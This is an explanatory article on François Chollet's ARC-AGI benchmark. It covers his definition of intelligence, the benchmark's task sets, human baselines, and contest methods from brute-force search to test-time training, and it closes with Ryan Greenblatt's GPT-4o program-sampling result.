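# ARC-AGI: Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus from 2019 to OpenAI's o3

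## What Chollet's benchmark measures and how its puzzles work

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of 1,000 coloured-grid puzzles that test how well a person or a computer program handles an unfamiliar problem. François Chollet, then a Google researcher already known for creating the deep learning library Keras, introduced it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). The corpus was later renamed ARC-AGI, after "artificial general intelligence", and became ARC-AGI-1 once a second version existed. People find most of the puzzles fairly easy, but computer programs did badly on them for about five years, which is a large part of why AI researchers paid attention.

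Each puzzle, or task, shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In a very simple example invented for illustration, the first input is a black three-by-three grid with one blue cell at the left end of the top row, and in the output the whole top row is blue. The second pair does the same with a red cell and the middle row, and the third with a green cell and the bottom row. The test input is a grid four rows high and five columns wide, with a yellow cell at the left end of the third row. The right answer is a grid of the same size whose third row is entirely yellow. A solver who took the rule to be "colour three cells" would match all three demonstrations but get the test wrong.

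Real tasks have richer rules. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (Ahn, Do and colleagues, 2026) describes one task in which the solver draws a blue outline around grey tiles, and another in which any group of fewer than three connected tiles of one colour turns green. Chollet's examples include a red object that slides until it touches a blue one and a diagonal line that bounces off an obstacle.

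A grid can use up to 10 colours and measure from one by one to 30 by 30 cells. Tasks have 3.3 demonstration pairs on average and usually one test input, occasionally two or three. The solver has to choose the height and width of the answer grid as well as the colour of every cell, and one wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Chollet gave solvers three attempts at each test input, to allow for slips and for tasks with some ambiguity. The only feedback was "correct" or "incorrect". Later contests allowed two attempts.

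### Why skill is a poor measure of intelligence

The puzzles come from an argument about what a test of intelligence should measure. AI researchers have usually measured skill at a fixed task, and Chollet's main example of how this goes wrong is chess. In the 1970s, many researchers thought chess drew on the whole range of human reasoning, because good players plan, remember and learn in several ways. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 without most of these abilities. Neither the program nor what its builders had learned was much use outside similar board games.

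Chollet argues that developers can "buy" skill, either by writing their own knowledge into the program, as the builders of Deep Blue did, or by supplying unlimited training data. He imagines a lookup table that stores situations from a video game with a good move for each, and responds to a new situation with the move stored for the most similar old one. With enough entries the table will play well, but it will have learned almost nothing it could use elsewhere. His real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably within days of its public release.

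A person's skill at chess is some evidence of intelligence, because people are not born knowing chess and must learn it using some more general ability. The inference does not hold for a machine that acquired the same skill in another way.

Chollet traces the habit of measuring skill to an old view of the mind as a collection of special-purpose programs. Marvin Minsky's 1968 definition of AI as making machines do things that "would require intelligence if done by humans" reflects this view. A rival view treats intelligence as a general ability to learn. Examples include John Locke's blank slate, Alan Turing's comparison of a child's brain to an empty notebook, and the neural network that starts out random and learns everything from data. Psychologists make a related distinction between crystallized intelligence, meaning learned knowledge and skills, and fluid intelligence, the ability to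 reason about unfamiliar problems.

Chollet thinks both views of the mind are wrong. People acquire most of their skills during their lives, but they learn quickly because they start with useful assumptions about objects, space and number. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over some range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how much the tasks differ from that experience.

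Chollet specifies "some range of tasks" because he believes intelligence always has a scope. He compares it to physical fitness. A fit person can climb mountains and swim across lakes, even though the human body evolved on the savanna, but no one is fit for the surface of Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points but surprisingly bad at finding the longest. Chollet therefore designed the benchmark to measure human-like intelligence rather than intelligence on a universal scale.

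### The formula

Chollet also gives the definition a mathematical form. For a single task it comes down to this:

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The full version weights each task by how much the tester values it, accounts for the different ways training might go, and averages over all tasks in the chosen range.

Chollet defines the terms using algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in a string of symbols by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones, but the shortest program that prints the results of a million coin flips is almost certainly about as long as the list of flips itself. H(A) is the length of the shortest program that produces A, and H(A | B) is the length of the shortest program that produces A when given B as input. If B contains most of A, then H(A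 | B) is small.

Let S be the shortest program that solves the task to a standard the tester chooses, and let T be the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples. The four terms are as follows.

- Skill is the average score, on fresh examples of the task, of the program that the learning system ends up producing.
- Generalization difficulty is H(S | T) ÷ H(S), the share of the solution that is still missing once T is in hand.
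- Priors are [H(S) − H(S | system)] ÷ H(S), where "system" means the learner before any training. This is the share of the solution that the learner already contains.
- Experience adds up, over every step of training, how much the new data shorten the remaining path to S, and divides the total by H(S). Information that is irrelevant, or that the learner has already absorbed, adds nothing.

Chollet describes generalization difficulty as the fraction of S that T "explains", but his formula gives the fraction that T leaves unexplained. The formula must be what he meant, because he then says that a task has zero difficulty when the shortest training solution already works on the test.

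His example uses three points on a line. A learner sees that x = −0.75 is labeled "false" and x = 0.15 is labeled "true", and must later label x = −0.1, which is also "true". One of the shortest programs that fits the two training points is "x is greater than 0", but it mislabels the third. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, because −0.1 is 0.25 from the "true" point and 0.65 from the "false" one. This goes against the usual advice to prefer the simplest rule that fits. Chollet argues that the simplest rule discards information that wasn't needed to fit past data, some of which may matter later.

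Chollet's intelligence formula uses a version of generalization difficulty that also lets the program read the learner's initial state: H(S | T, system) ÷ H(S). The same task can then be difficult for one system and easy for another whose developers anticipated it. For example, two hypothetical systems might reach the same skill, set at 1, on the same task, and so tie on a leaderboard. The first has little built in, with a difficulty of 0.6, priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.3, so its result is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5. The second has the same experience but priors of 0.6, and because so much of the answer is built in, its difficulty is only 0.2. Its result is 0.2 ÷ (0.6 + 0.3), or about 0.22.

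Nobody can work out these numbers for a real system, because there is no general method for finding the length of the shortest program. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), the logician Yuri Gurevich points out that no computable function even stays within a fixed distance of that length. He also shows that generalization difficulty depends heavily on the programming language used to measure length. Suppose the top of the fraction is 1 and the bottom is 100, which makes the task easy. In a language where every program is a million symbols longer, the fraction becomes 1,000,001 ÷ 1,000,100, and the same task is almost as hard as a task can be. One could avoid this by settling on a single language with very little built into it, which Gurevich grants works in principle. In his view, the mathematics is more an inspiration for Chollet's approach than its basis.

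A score on the benchmark is the percentage of tasks that the test-taker solved, so it isn't calculated with the formula either. The design holds some of the formula's terms roughly steady, since everyone sees the same few demonstrations and the tasks require little prior knowledge. But the score doesn't measure how much knowledge or training a system started with, and a system may have trained on the published tasks, as OpenAI's o3-preview had when it took the test in December 2024. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the contests, says in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* that this much later version is the first in the series with a formal measure of learning efficiency.

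### Built-in knowledge and the sets of tasks

A test for both people and machines should not reward knowledge that only one of them has. Chollet therefore tried to make the tasks require only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, the basic notions that humans seem to have from birth or early childhood. He lists four kinds.

The first is objects. Connected cells, or cells of the same colour, belong together, and objects persist behind noise or other objects and affect each other by contact. The second is goals, as when a line seems to be trying to reach a target, though Chollet suspects a solver could manage without this one. The third is number, which covers counting, comparing and simple addition with quantities up to about 10. The last is elementary geometry, which covers lines, symmetry, rotation, scaling, and the difference between inside and outside. The puzzles contain no words, arrows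 or pictures of real things.

The tasks now fall into four sets.

| Set | Tasks | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public training set | 400 | Practice; the easier of the two published sets |
| Public evaluation set | 400 | Developers' own tests; harder |
| Semi-private set | 100 | Tests of commercial models over the internet |
| Private set | 100 | Scoring of contest entries, offline |

In 2019 there were only three sets, because Chollet kept back a single private set of 200 tasks. The first public contest, in 2020, used 100 of those as its test, according to Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev's *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023). Later contests up to 2024 reused the same 100. Contest programs run without internet access, which keeps the tasks secret. Models such as GPT-4o can't be tested this way, because they run on their owners' computers and have to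 receive each task over the internet. In mid-2024 the organisers hand-picked another 100 unpublished tasks for these models, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* page. This set is only "semi-private", since a company could in principle keep the tasks it receives.

The organisers intended all the evaluation sets to be equally hard, but found in 2024 that they probably were not. The winning program of the 2020 contest scored 39% on the public evaluation set and 17% on the semi-private one. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21% and 14%. In *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, ARC Prize offers several possible reasons: the sets are small, models may have seen the public answers online, developers may have fitted their programs to the public tasks, and nobody had calibrated the difficulty. The 2020 winner's 22-point drop is too large to be explained by chance with sets of this size,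 but it is harder to choose between the other explanations. Until that is settled, a score means little unless one knows which set it comes from.

### How well people do

Chollet's argument depends on ordinary people being able to solve the puzzles, and at first the evidence for this was thin. In 2019 he reported that each task had been solved by at least one of three people with high IQs, who worked without communicating. Two people tested the private set, scoring 97% and 98% and together solving every task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the contest. These results show that people can solve the tasks, but they are very weak evidence of how the average person would do. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *ARC-AGI-2* that the hidden tasks never had an official human baseline measured under consistent conditions.

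The figure of about 85% often cited as "human level" most likely comes from *Fast and flexible*, a 2021 paper by Johnson, Vong and colleagues. They recruited 95 paid workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave each 10 tasks from a pool of 40. With three attempts per task, people solved 83.8% of tasks on average. But the 40 tasks came from the easier training set, and the researchers had excluded any with an output larger than 15 by 15 cells. The program that won the 2020 contest solved 57.5% of these 40 tasks, but only about 21% of the contest's hidden ones. Its developer could practise on the training set, which explains some of the gap, but 85% still looks like a generous estimate of how people would do on the harder sets.

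A larger New York University study, *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), supports that. It tested 1,729 Mechanical Turk workers across all 800 published tasks. Most workers got five random tasks, and each task went to 10 to 12 people on average. Workers had no time limit on a task and were told after each attempt whether it was right. The average success rates were as follows:

| Attempts allowed | Public training set | Public evaluation set |
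|---|---|---|
| One | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Two | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Three | 76.2% | 64.2% |

The same study also reports a much higher figure, the 98.8% of tasks in each set that at least one worker solved. This shows that almost every task can be solved by someone in a small random group, not that a typical member would score that high. If each person had only a 35% chance of solving a certain task, the chance that at least one out of ten would solve it would still be almost 99%.

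The averages have their own problems. About a quarter of the workers on the evaluation set quit before finishing, and the three-attempt average could be anywhere from 55.9% to 68.9%, depending on what one assumes about the tasks they skipped. Motivation is also a problem. Workers received $10, plus a possible $1 bonus, and one in six of those on the evaluation set solved none of their tasks. LeGris and colleagues describe the averages as how a paid internet worker will typically perform at that rate of pay.

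Results from Ahn and colleagues suggest how much the circumstances of testing affect people's scores. They gave 75 training-set tasks, with three attempts at each, to 40 people recruited through a university job board. An experimenter watched over a video call, and the participants solved about 90% of the tasks. A group of 220 online workers solved about 80% of the same tasks, even though the researchers had already excluded anyone who solved ten or fewer.

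The nearest human comparison for a machine that gets two attempts on the public evaluation set is the average online worker's score of about 60%. The 97% and 98% are two capable people's scores on the private set. No similar average exists for either of the unpublished sets, which matter most for judging machines.

### The weaknesses Chollet listed

Chollet's paper lists the benchmark's shortcomings. He had no measure of how much generalization each task demanded, although his definition of intelligence depends on it. Scoring each task as right or wrong was crude, and he would have preferred a test that let the solver keep asking for new examples and scored it on how much feedback it needed. He was also unsure whether psychologists had correctly identified the knowledge humans are born with, or whether his puzzles captured it.

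A more serious worry was that the puzzles might have shortcuts. There are only a thousand tasks, and some share ideas, so a program might exploit the overlap without anything one would call intelligence. Chollet planned public contests partly to find out whether shortcuts existed, reasoning that people competing for a prize would soon discover them.

Most importantly, Chollet had not established the test's validity. In psychology, a test is valid if scores on it predict how people do at other tasks, and nobody had shown this for ARC, in humans or in machines. Chollet nevertheless suggested that a program with human-level results would be able to learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations. He noted in support that people's scores on similar IQ tests predict their success at other mental work. This seems to me the weakest step in the paper, because by his own argument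 about chess, a correlation that holds among humans need not hold for a machine that gets its score in some other way.

Gurevich raises the same difficulty with the definition in his essay. He accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is one manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that it covers everything people ordinarily mean by the word. He also asked Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, about it. Valiant replied that Chollet certainly has a model, and asked what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to.

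Chollet called his expectations "highly speculative". He compared them to the hopes that the AI pioneer Allen Newell had placed in chess in 1973, and wrote that they could be entirely wrong, especially if the puzzles could be solved by unintelligent shortcuts. He imagined a solver that would search through many small candidate programs for each task and keep those that reproduced the demonstrations.

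## Contest programs, from brute-force search in 2020 to test-time training in 2024

Chollet's sketch of this solver begins with a small programming language for grids. Its basic commands would capture Core Knowledge, such as finding, counting, and rotating objects. For each task, the solver would combine commands into candidate programs, keep those that fit the demonstrations, rank them by a rule such as how short they are, and run the best three on the test input. Researchers call this program search, or program synthesis. Chollet expected the language to be hard to write, because nobody had a complete list of what the tasks might require.

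### The 2020 winner

Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions, ran the first contest in 2020. Johan Sokrates Wind won it under the username "icecuber", with a program that follows the sketch fairly closely and uses no machine learning. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (Bober-Irizar and Banerjee, 2024) explains how it works. Wind wrote 42 grid operations by hand, such as cropping a grid or filling in the inside of an object. Some have several versions, such as one for erasing each of the ten colours, which brings the total to 142.

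Suppose the input shows several shapes, and the output is the largest one, mirrored. The program applies every operation to all the demonstration inputs and the test input, then applies every operation again to the results. After a step or two, one of the results contains only the largest shape. Mirroring it produces grids that match all the demonstration outputs, so the program's answer is the mirrored shape from the test input.

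The search is limited by how fast the number of possible programs grows with their length. With 100 operations, each added step multiplies the number by 100, so there are 100 million four-step programs and 10 billion five-step programs. Wind's search stopped at four steps, where its 142 operations give about 407 million programs. Many programs produce the same result, for example because rotating a grid by 180 degrees twice changes nothing, so the search stored each distinct result only once. That still left up to 10 million results for a single task.

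Operations that combine two grids would make this far worse, because 10 million results form 100 trillion pairs. Wind therefore allowed only operations that take one grid. If no result matched the demonstrations exactly, a separate routine stacked several results, each time adding the one that best accounted for the cells still unexplained.

The program scored 20.6% on the private set, about half its score on the public evaluation set. According to Xu, Khalil and Sanner's *Graphs, Constraints, and Search for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2022), Wind had designed the language by first solving 200 published tasks by hand. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee report that 100 tasks from the evaluation set shaped the language, which probably explains a good part of the gap between the two scores. *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (2023) points out that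 adding operations in this way also adds prior knowledge, which makes a system less intelligent by Chollet's own measure.

A program could also match the demonstrations and still get the test wrong. Xu and colleagues found that on 31 tasks that involve moving objects, Wind's program matched the demonstrations in 21 but got the test right in only 15.

### Had progress stalled?

No deep learning entry scored above 1% in the 2020 contest, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored 0% when researchers asked it directly for the answers. Lab42, a non-profit AI laboratory in Davos, then worked with Chollet to run two more contests, the "ARCathons" of 2022 and 2023. The best programs in the 2023 contest reached 30%, according to *MADIL* (2025), a paper on program synthesis for the benchmark. By the end of that year the record was 33%.

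Bober-Irizar and Banerjee adapted DreamCoder, a system in which a neural network learns to guess which operations a task needs, so that the search can try promising programs first. The network nearly doubled the number of training-set tasks solved in the same time. But after trying 3.1 billion programs on the 800 published tasks, the system solved only 88. GPT-4 solved 117 by writing out the answer grids directly, and Wind's program solved 369.

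When ARC Prize (2024) announced the results of its first contest, it wrote that progress towards general intelligence "had stalled" before the contest began. It argued that every notable AI system was a large language model of the same kind, and that the public expected larger versions to be enough. Scores on the benchmark had risen slowly, which fits this account.

According to the same announcement, teams in 2020 had together solved 49% of the private tasks, all using some form of brute-force search. ARC Prize concluded that a large share of the tasks are poor tests of general intelligence. If so, better search might have raised the record well above 33% without any advance towards general intelligence, and the years of slow progress are weak evidence that no such advance occurred. However, the 49% overstates what any one program could have done, because it combines the successes of many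 teams, and a single program would have to choose among the different answers.

Another possible explanation is that few people were trying. The record rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 contest, which drew 1,430 teams. Most of that rise came from a technique that researchers had described for image recognition in 2020.

### ARC Prize 2024 and test-time training

Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched ARC Prize in June 2024. The prize fund was about $1 million, including $600,000 for a team that reached 85% on the private set. Entries ran on Kaggle without an internet connection and had 12 hours to solve the 100 tasks, or about seven minutes each. They could use either one Nvidia P100 graphics card or two T4 cards, and the eventual winners used the T4s.

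No team reached 85%. MindsAI had the highest score, 55.5%, but chose not to publish its code and so could not win a prize. The ARChitects won first place with 53.5%, and the next two teams each scored 40%.

Both leading teams relied on test-time training. A language model's internal settings, or weights, normally stay fixed while it answers questions, but test-time training adjusts them using the current task's demonstration pairs. Three or four pairs are far too few to train a network from scratch, so developers put most of their work into preparing the model beforehand and getting as much training as possible from those pairs.

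*MADIL* credits MindsAI with pioneering training on very large sets of synthetic puzzles. To make such puzzles for *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024), Li, Hu and colleagues wrote 160 short Python programs, each of which solves one task from the training set and can generate new inputs for it. Language models then mixed and varied these programs to produce 200,000 new puzzles. In *The LLM ARChitect*, the ARChitects' account of their entry, Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann report training their best model on all of these puzzles plus variations of published tasks, about 531,000 examples in total.

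In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024), Akyürek, Damani and colleagues turn each task into many small practice tasks by hiding one demonstration output and asking the model to predict it from the other pairs. A task with three pairs gives three practice tasks, or six if the remaining two pairs can come in either order. Rotating and reflecting the grids in all eight possible ways turns those six into 48, and swapping colours makes many more. These changes usually preserve the puzzle's rule.

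**Retraining on the task.** The model trains briefly on these exercises, answers the test input, then discards what it learned and moves on to the next task. To save time, Akyürek and colleagues adjust only a small set of added weights. The ARChitects trained on the hidden tasks in two large batches because they found that training separately for each task helped only slightly and took too long.

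A language model reads a grid row by row, so it can miss a vertical pattern that would be obvious if the grid were turned on its side. The ARChitects' program therefore collects likely answers from several rotated and recoloured versions of the task. It then computes each answer's probability under eight versions and multiplies the results, which favours answers that are fairly likely in every version. For example, an answer with a probability of 0.5 in one version and 0.01 in another gets 0.005, and loses to an answer with 0.2 in both, which gets 0.04. On 100 evaluation tasks held back from training, the candidates included the right answer about 80% of the time. Picking by the product instead of the model's original probabilities raised the score from 60.5% to 72.5%.

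Akyürek and colleagues measured the effect of retraining on a model with 8 billion parameters. It scored 18.3% on the public evaluation set without test-time training, and 47.1% with test-time training and voting over transformed versions. The demonstrations therefore contain information that the model could not use just by reading them. In tests with a smaller model, leaving out the rotations and other changes during retraining reduced the number of tasks solved by more than half.

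### Writing a program or drawing the answer

Predicting the answer grid directly, as these models do, is called transduction, while writing a program and running it to produce the grid is called induction. Li and colleagues compared the two by training one copy of a language model to write Python programs and another to write answer grids, using the same puzzles for both. The induction model generated up to 20,000 programs per task and solved 38% of the public evaluation set. The transduction model solved 43% with test-time training.

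The researchers were surprised that the two copies solved different tasks. In their smaller experiments, each copy failed most of the tasks that the other solved, and the split stayed much the same when they retrained both from different random starting points. Programs were better at counting and at rules that combine several steps, where a small error ruins the result. Loose visual judgments, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or vertical, are awkward to put into code, and direct prediction handled them better.

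Program generation and direct prediction are easy to combine because a program can be checked against the demonstrations. The system uses a program's answer if that program reproduces all the demonstrations, and falls back on direct prediction if none does. About 9% of the programs that fit the demonstrations still got the test wrong, but the combination scored 56.75%.

Better test-time training narrows the difference but doesn't remove it. Li and colleagues' direct model originally solved 42.2% of the tasks that their program writer could solve. With Akyürek and colleagues' method, it solved 73.5% of those tasks and 53% of the whole evaluation set. Adding the program writer raised the score on the whole set to 62.8%. The two teams jointly submitted this combination, which scored 47.5% on the semi-private set.

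Contest entrants had far less computing power. Li and colleagues' scaled-down version, which tried only a few hundred programs per task and did no test-time training, scored 19% on the private set. The part that wrote programs scored 4% on its own. This helps explain why direct prediction did so well on Kaggle, while program search did well among people who could pay for larger models. Jeremy Berman, for instance, used a commercial language model to write up to 500 programs per task and improve the best ones, according to ARC Prize.

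| System | Private | Semi-private | Public evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindsAI | 55.5% | – | – |
| The ARChitects | 53.5% | – | – |
| Jeremy Berman | – | 53.6% | 58.5% |
| Akyürek and colleagues with Li and colleagues | – | 47.5% | 62.8% |
| Li and colleagues, scaled down | 19% | – | 36.5% |

### Problems with the private set

The table's scores are hard to compare across test sets. The joint entry scored 15 points lower on the semi-private set than on the public one, and the scaled-down system scored 17 points lower on the private set than on the public one. Because the sets probably differ in difficulty, 47.5% on one hidden set isn't necessarily a worse result than 53.5% on the other.

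By then four contests had also used the private set, and ARC Prize estimates that entrants had received about 10,000 scores on it. Scores don't reveal the puzzles, but developers can use them to find out which version of a program works better on those particular puzzles. The ARChitects, for example, found that a stricter probability cut-off for candidate answers worked better on Kaggle than on their own test tasks. In 2020 the final ranking didn't even use a separate set, as Weights & Biases' *Thoughts on the ARC benchmark* complained. With only 100 tasks, the luck of which ones are chosen typically moves a score near 50% by about five points, so the two-point gap between MindsAI and the ARChitects means very little.

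In December 2024 Chollet reported that a large ensemble of low-compute Kaggle entries could score 81% on the private set, four points below the grand prize threshold and far above the best single entry. The ensemble could beat its best member by that much only if its members solved different tasks. It seems that a large enough collection of specialised programs could cover most of the benchmark, which is close to the sort of shortcut Chollet had hoped the contests would expose.

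### Does a high score need broad intelligence?

Li and colleagues ask whether training on 400,000 synthetic puzzles, their largest collection, is cheating on a benchmark about learning from a few examples. They answer that the real training data are the 160 programs they wrote by hand, and that the rest is computation. This is only partly convincing, because those programs are human solutions to the training tasks, and Chollet's formula counts both built-in knowledge and experience against a system. Guillermo Barbadillo, who took second place in 2024, makes a related point in the research notes *State of the art*, rating Ryan Greenblatt's program sampling with GPT-4o above MindsAI's result because nobody had trained GPT-4o specially for such puzzles.

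There is also some evidence that the tasks that are hard for the models differ from those that are hard for people. When Li and colleagues sorted the evaluation tasks by how many people had solved them, their models scored above the human average on the hardest fifth and below it on the easiest fifth.

The winning team, the ARChitects, started with a general language model but cut its vocabulary from more than 120,000 symbols to 64, which left it able to handle little except grids. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025) reports that a later version scored 71.6% on the public evaluation set, at about two cents per task. Average online workers scored 60% with two attempts. Before the test, the only puzzles the model trained on were variations of the 400 training tasks, though the original model's broad training on text may also have contributed to the result.

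Two much smaller networks from 2025 weaken that argument, because neither learned from text. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as the ARChitects' model. It stores a draft answer and a set of working notes as numbers. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the draft, and repeats this cycle up to 16 times. *ARC Prize 2025* reports a score of 45% for the model, five times what GPT-4o scored on the public evaluation set when asked for answers directly.

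CompressARC, by Liao and Gu, has 76,000 parameters and no pretraining. For each puzzle, it starts with random weights and runs for about 20 minutes on an ordinary gaming graphics card, searching for the most compact description of the puzzle, on the theory that a short description will capture the rule. It solved 20% of the evaluation tasks, about the same share that Wind's program solved of the private tasks.

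By Chollet's definition, CompressARC may be the more interesting of the two because it gets its skill from almost no experience, although its designers built knowledge of grids and symmetry into the network. But neither network can do anything except solve grid puzzles, so a score of 45% can't by itself show that a system is broadly intelligent. Neither comes close to 85%, and the tasks they fail could require broader intelligence, though the 81% ensemble suggests that few do.

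## Ryan Greenblatt's 2024 result with GPT-4o

Chollet approved of test-time training because he thought it fixed the main flaw of language models. In June 2024, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast episode *Francois Chollet*, he argued that these models fail his puzzles because they don't learn while answering. A model's weights stop changing when training ends, so in his view a prompt can only retrieve a program the model has already memorized. His example was the Caesar cipher, which hides a message by shifting every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common online, but not nine. A model that had learned the general method would find every shift equally easy.

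Patel objected that Google's Gemini 1.5 had translated a language with fewer than 200 speakers after receiving a dictionary and a grammar book in its prompt, which looked a lot like learning. Chollet assumed that the model had found a suitable template in its training data. He said that if models could write even simple new programs, they should be able to solve the puzzles, since each needs only a short Python program. In ARC Prize's tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored only 9% on the public evaluation set and 5% on the semi-private set when asked for the answer grids directly.

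Near the end of the interview, Patel mentioned that two friends had stayed up the night before and got Anthropic's Claude Opus to solve 25% of the public tasks. They were Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Knoop said that a score above 50% from a closed model would probably persuade the organisers to allow more computing power. About a week later, Greenblatt's *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024) reported exactly 50% on a sample of public evaluation tasks, after six days of work and about $40,000 in fees to OpenAI.

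### From grids to programs

GPT-4o often misreported the colours and shapes in images of grids, and it could not read the colours at all when the grid was larger than about 12 by 12 cells. Greenblatt therefore gave it each grid both as an image and in several text layouts. One labelled every cell as a spreadsheet does (A7, B3). Another listed the cells that each connected shape occupied, and a third described each shape as if it were in the top left corner, so that identical shapes in different places looked the same. When the input and output grids were the same size, the prompt could also list the cells that changed colour.

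The prompt includes several examples that Greenblatt wrote by hand. Each one contains reasoning about what the rule is, then about how to put it into code, followed by the code itself. He used one set of examples for tasks in which the grid changes size and another for the rest.

GPT-4o then wrote about 5,000 programs for each task. Greenblatt's software ran them on the demonstrations and picked the 12 incorrect programs that came closest, judged mainly by how many cells were wrong. It showed GPT-4o each one's output and asked for a corrected version. This produced about 3,000 more programs, with the most attempts going to the closest programs. The software skipped this step for tasks where at least 32 programs already fit the demonstrations.

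Finally, Greenblatt took a vote among the programs that fit all the demonstrations and used the three most common test outputs as his three attempts. Voting helps because a program can fit the demonstrations by accident, as one following the "colour three cells" rule does in the row-filling puzzle. Such a program is outvoted if most of the others follow the real rule.

### What each part added

Greenblatt measured these scores on 100 tasks from the public evaluation set:

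| Version | Programs per task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt, with a plain text grid | 1,024 | 25% |
| Spreadsheet labels and separate examples by grid size | 1,024 | 27% |
| Best prompt, which adds the list of changed cells | 1,024 | 30% |
| Best prompt | 2,048 | 34% |
| All prompts combined | 5,120 | 37% |
| All prompts combined, plus revision | about 8,160 | 50% |

Revision helped most, which surprised Greenblatt. It fixed about a fifth of the 63% of tasks that were still unsolved, adding about 13 points to the score of 37%. On easier tasks from the training set, where fewer failures remained, revision added only six points, for a final score of 72%.

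More sampling also helped, but each doubling of the number of programs added only about three points. Going from 34% to 50% by sampling alone would take a little over five doublings, for a total that Greenblatt put at roughly 100,000 programs per task. With the first prompt, it would have taken 1.5 million.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) estimates that beating the benchmark this way would take over 100 million programs per task. Greenblatt's figures lead to about the same number. If revision always fixes a fifth of the failures, a final score of 85% requires about 81% before revision. That is 47 points above the 34% reached with 2,048 programs, and gaining them would take almost 16 more doublings, to about 110 million programs. The 100 million is only a rough guess, because a straight-line trend in scores would eventually pass 100%, and Greenblatt expected his to fail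 within ten more doublings, by around two million programs.

### The correction

Greenblatt's title called his 50% "SoTA" (state of the art). He had compared it with an earlier record of 34%, but that record came from the private set, which he had assumed was about as hard as the public one. Readers pointed out that the system with the 34% record had scored about 52% on the public evaluation set, and that another system had reached at least 60%. Greenblatt agreed, added a correction, and wrote that he wouldn't have claimed a record had he known. The 50% also had a standard error of five points because he had tested on a sample of 100 tasks.

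His method broke the contest's limits on internet access and computing time, so ARC Prize ran a version with 2,048 programs per task on its new semi-private set instead. It scored 43%, compared with 42% on the public evaluation set, and took first place on the leaderboard for systems allowed to use the internet.

This mattered because the public tasks and their answers are on GitHub, a code-sharing site often used for training data. If GPT-4o had been reproducing memorized answers, or if Greenblatt had fitted his prompts too closely to the public tasks, the score should have dropped on the unpublished ones. Wind's 2020 program fell from 39% to 17% on the same two sets. With only 100 hidden tasks, a small effect could have gone unnoticed, but leakage can't account for most of the result.

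It remained unclear who held the record. MindsAI reached 43% on the private set that summer, but nobody had run its system and Greenblatt's on the same hidden tasks.

### Did GPT-4o learn anything?

Greenblatt thinks his result makes it impossible to hold all three of these claims:

- Scoring about 50% on the public evaluation set requires at least a little learning on each task.
- Choosing among some 6,000 programs doesn't count as learning.
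- Language models never learn from what is in their prompts.

Greenblatt rejects the last claim. He thinks GPT-4o does learn from a prompt (researchers call this "in-context learning"), though much less competently than people do.

Chollet can easily reject the claim about choosing. He had told Patel that program search is a form of machine learning, so the learning could have happened in the search, with GPT-4o only supplying suggestions. Greenblatt answers that 6,000 random Python programs would never contain the right one. Arithmetic supports him, because picking one program out of 6,000 supplies less than 13 bits of information, about as much as two typed characters, and the rest of the program had to come from GPT-4o.

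But we can't tell from this result whether GPT-4o learned the rule or assembled it from memory. Knoop and Chollet (2024), in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, compare a language model to a database of programs, with the prompt as a query. Chollet grants that models store reusable pieces of programs and can therefore generalize a little. When Patel suggested on the podcast that language models were early on a spectrum leading to general intelligence, Chollet replied, "I think so." By then the disagreement was largely about how far a model can generalize beyond its training data.

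Theoretical work hasn't settled the matter either. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) prove results for a model trained on a mix of many hidden tasks, and conclude that the prompt mostly helps the model identify the task. That is close to Chollet's view, but their results don't cover tasks missing from the training mix, which are the ones he cares about. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) show that a prompt's effect on one block of a language model is mathematically equivalent to a small change in that block's weights. The fact that the weights are frozen is therefore a weaker argument against learning than it first seems, since a prompt can have the same effect as a temporary update. The textbook-style *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls in-context learning "learning" but not "training".

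The claim that scoring 50% requires learning is also weaker than Greenblatt suggests, because brute-force programs from the 2020 contest had together solved 49% of the private tasks. He acknowledges that hand-built grid languages and training on huge numbers of similar puzzles could get around the need to learn, but says this applies much less to his method, which used neither.

### Is a model with a code interpreter still a language model?

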